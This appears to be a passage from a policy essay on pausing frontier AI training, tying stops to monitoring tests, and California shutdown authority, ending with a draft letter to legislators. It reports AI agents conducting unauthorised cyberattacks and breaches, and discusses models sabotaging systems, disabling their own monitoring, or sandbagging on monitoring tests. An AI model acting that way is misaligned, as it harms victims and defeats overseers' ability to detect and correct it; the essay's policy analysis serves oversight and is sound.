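### Would anyone spend the time on alignment?

A company that agreed not to train a larger model for six months could use the time to improve its products, build data centres and develop better training methods to use later. When the pause ended, it might jump straight to where it would have been without one. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Outsiders couldn't tell how much had stopped there or at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

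Another objection is that safety researchers need the newest models. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about agents that break into servers from a year's pause at GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless for this reason. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. This is only his impression, but it suggests a month of delay is worth more now than in 2019. A sensible pause would stop companies from training the next model while letting researchers study the current one.

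Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere about slowing down. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly, and ask why officials don't use existing laws. California began trying this in November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it begins only after the harm has happened.

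Executives' motives would matter a great deal in a voluntary slowdown, because the executives would decide what counted as slowing down. Their motives would matter much less if a law stopped a company whenever it failed a test.

### Tying a stop to a test result

Mowshowitz favours requiring any company that can't pass safety requirements to pause frontier training until it can. To make such a rule checkable, legislators have to specify the test, what counts as failing, what the company must stop, and what lets it resume.

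One suitable test measures how well the company's monitoring works. Evaluators instruct a model to sabotage the company's systems in a sealed environment, and count how often the company's monitors catch it. OpenAI has already run tests like this on Astra. If the monitors catch 95% of 300 independent attempts, their true detection rate is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of that. The test should also include harmless work, to show how many false alarms the monitors raise.

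This test is useful because it doesn't depend on a model misbehaving unprompted while evaluators watch. But a model might sabotage less skilfully on request than it would for its own reasons. A developer could also tune its monitors to the attempts it had already seen, so evaluators would have to keep inventing new ones. A pass would show only that the developer would probably notice certain kinds of sabotage, not that the model was aligned.

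A rule like this doesn't require anyone to settle how long alignment will take. The stop applies only if a company's monitoring fails, and it lasts until the company fixes it, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to spend that time on the fault. Foreign rivals could still catch up somewhat, but a three-week stop would use up much less of the company's lead than a year-long pause.

False alarms would be expensive. If a company with good monitoring had a 5% chance of failing each quarterly test through bad luck, it would have about a 19% chance of at least one wrongful stop a year. An immediate retest would prevent most of these stops. Another risk is that legislators would set the pass mark at whatever companies already achieve. The 95% pass mark is a judgement, and an agency should be able to raise it as monitoring improves.

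### California's off switch

A demand to stop is of little use if the company can't shut its model down. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

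SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement. Kuang reports that Newsom revived the idea on September 18, 2026, but his order only asked experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The experts' November recommendations would require large developers to show they can shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

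A duty to maintain a kill switch would mostly require a company to prepare in advance. The company would need an up-to-date list of everywhere the model runs, including training clusters, test machines, employees' coding tools and the cloud companies that serve it to customers. Someone on call at all hours would need the authority to stop every copy without waiting for an executive. Hospitals and other customers would need a backup, because a company will hesitate to switch off a model if doing so would itself cause an emergency. Regular drills would show how long a shutdown takes and which copies people forgot.

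The company should also preserve the logs and a sealed copy of the model so that investigators can still question it. METR couldn't question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Shutting down the developer's copies has no effect on copies elsewhere. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, other people can run the model on their own machines, and neither the developer nor California can shut it down. For such models, the important decision comes before publication. A shutdown also doesn't return stolen data.

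An off switch also doesn't help if nobody decides to use it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI seems to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. A state official with the legal power to intervene would have done no better without knowing about those red flags. To be of any use, a shutdown power needs faster reporting, such as the November recommendations' proposal to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

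A government could also misuse the power to switch off a company's main product for political ends. It should have to give written reasons for any shutdown order, and a judge should review the order within days.

### A conditional stop to ask for

A constituent could send the following to a member of Congress. Californians could also send it to their state legislators, without the last paragraph.

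> Please require every developer of frontier AI models to meet the following conditions. Every three months, and before the developer starts training a more capable model, evaluators it did not choose should instruct its most capable model to attempt at least 300 varied acts of sabotage in a sealed environment. The developer passes if its everyday monitoring catches at least 95% of them and raises few enough false alarms on ordinary work for staff to investigate each one the same day. A developer that fails may ask for one immediate retest with new attempts. If the developer fails, or if one of its models breaks into an outside system or disables its own monitoring without being told to, the developer should stop all training of more capable models within 24 hours and stop the model involved from acting without a person's approval. It may still study that model in a sealed environment and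 serve customers with unaffected models. Training may resume when the developer has explained the cause in writing and the evaluators have confirmed the fix, using attempts the developer has not seen. The responsible agency should decide within 14 days of receiving the evaluators' results, and the developer should be able to appeal to a judge. A developer that keeps training during a stop should pay at least its average daily revenue for each day it does so. Twice a year, every developer should also demonstrate to the agency that it can halt every copy of a model it controls, including copies at cloud companies, and report how long this took. It should keep the logs and a sealed copy of any model it shuts down in an emergency. Please also fund the tools needed to check whether companies in other countries meet the same conditions, and ask the administration to seek an agreement on them with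 China.
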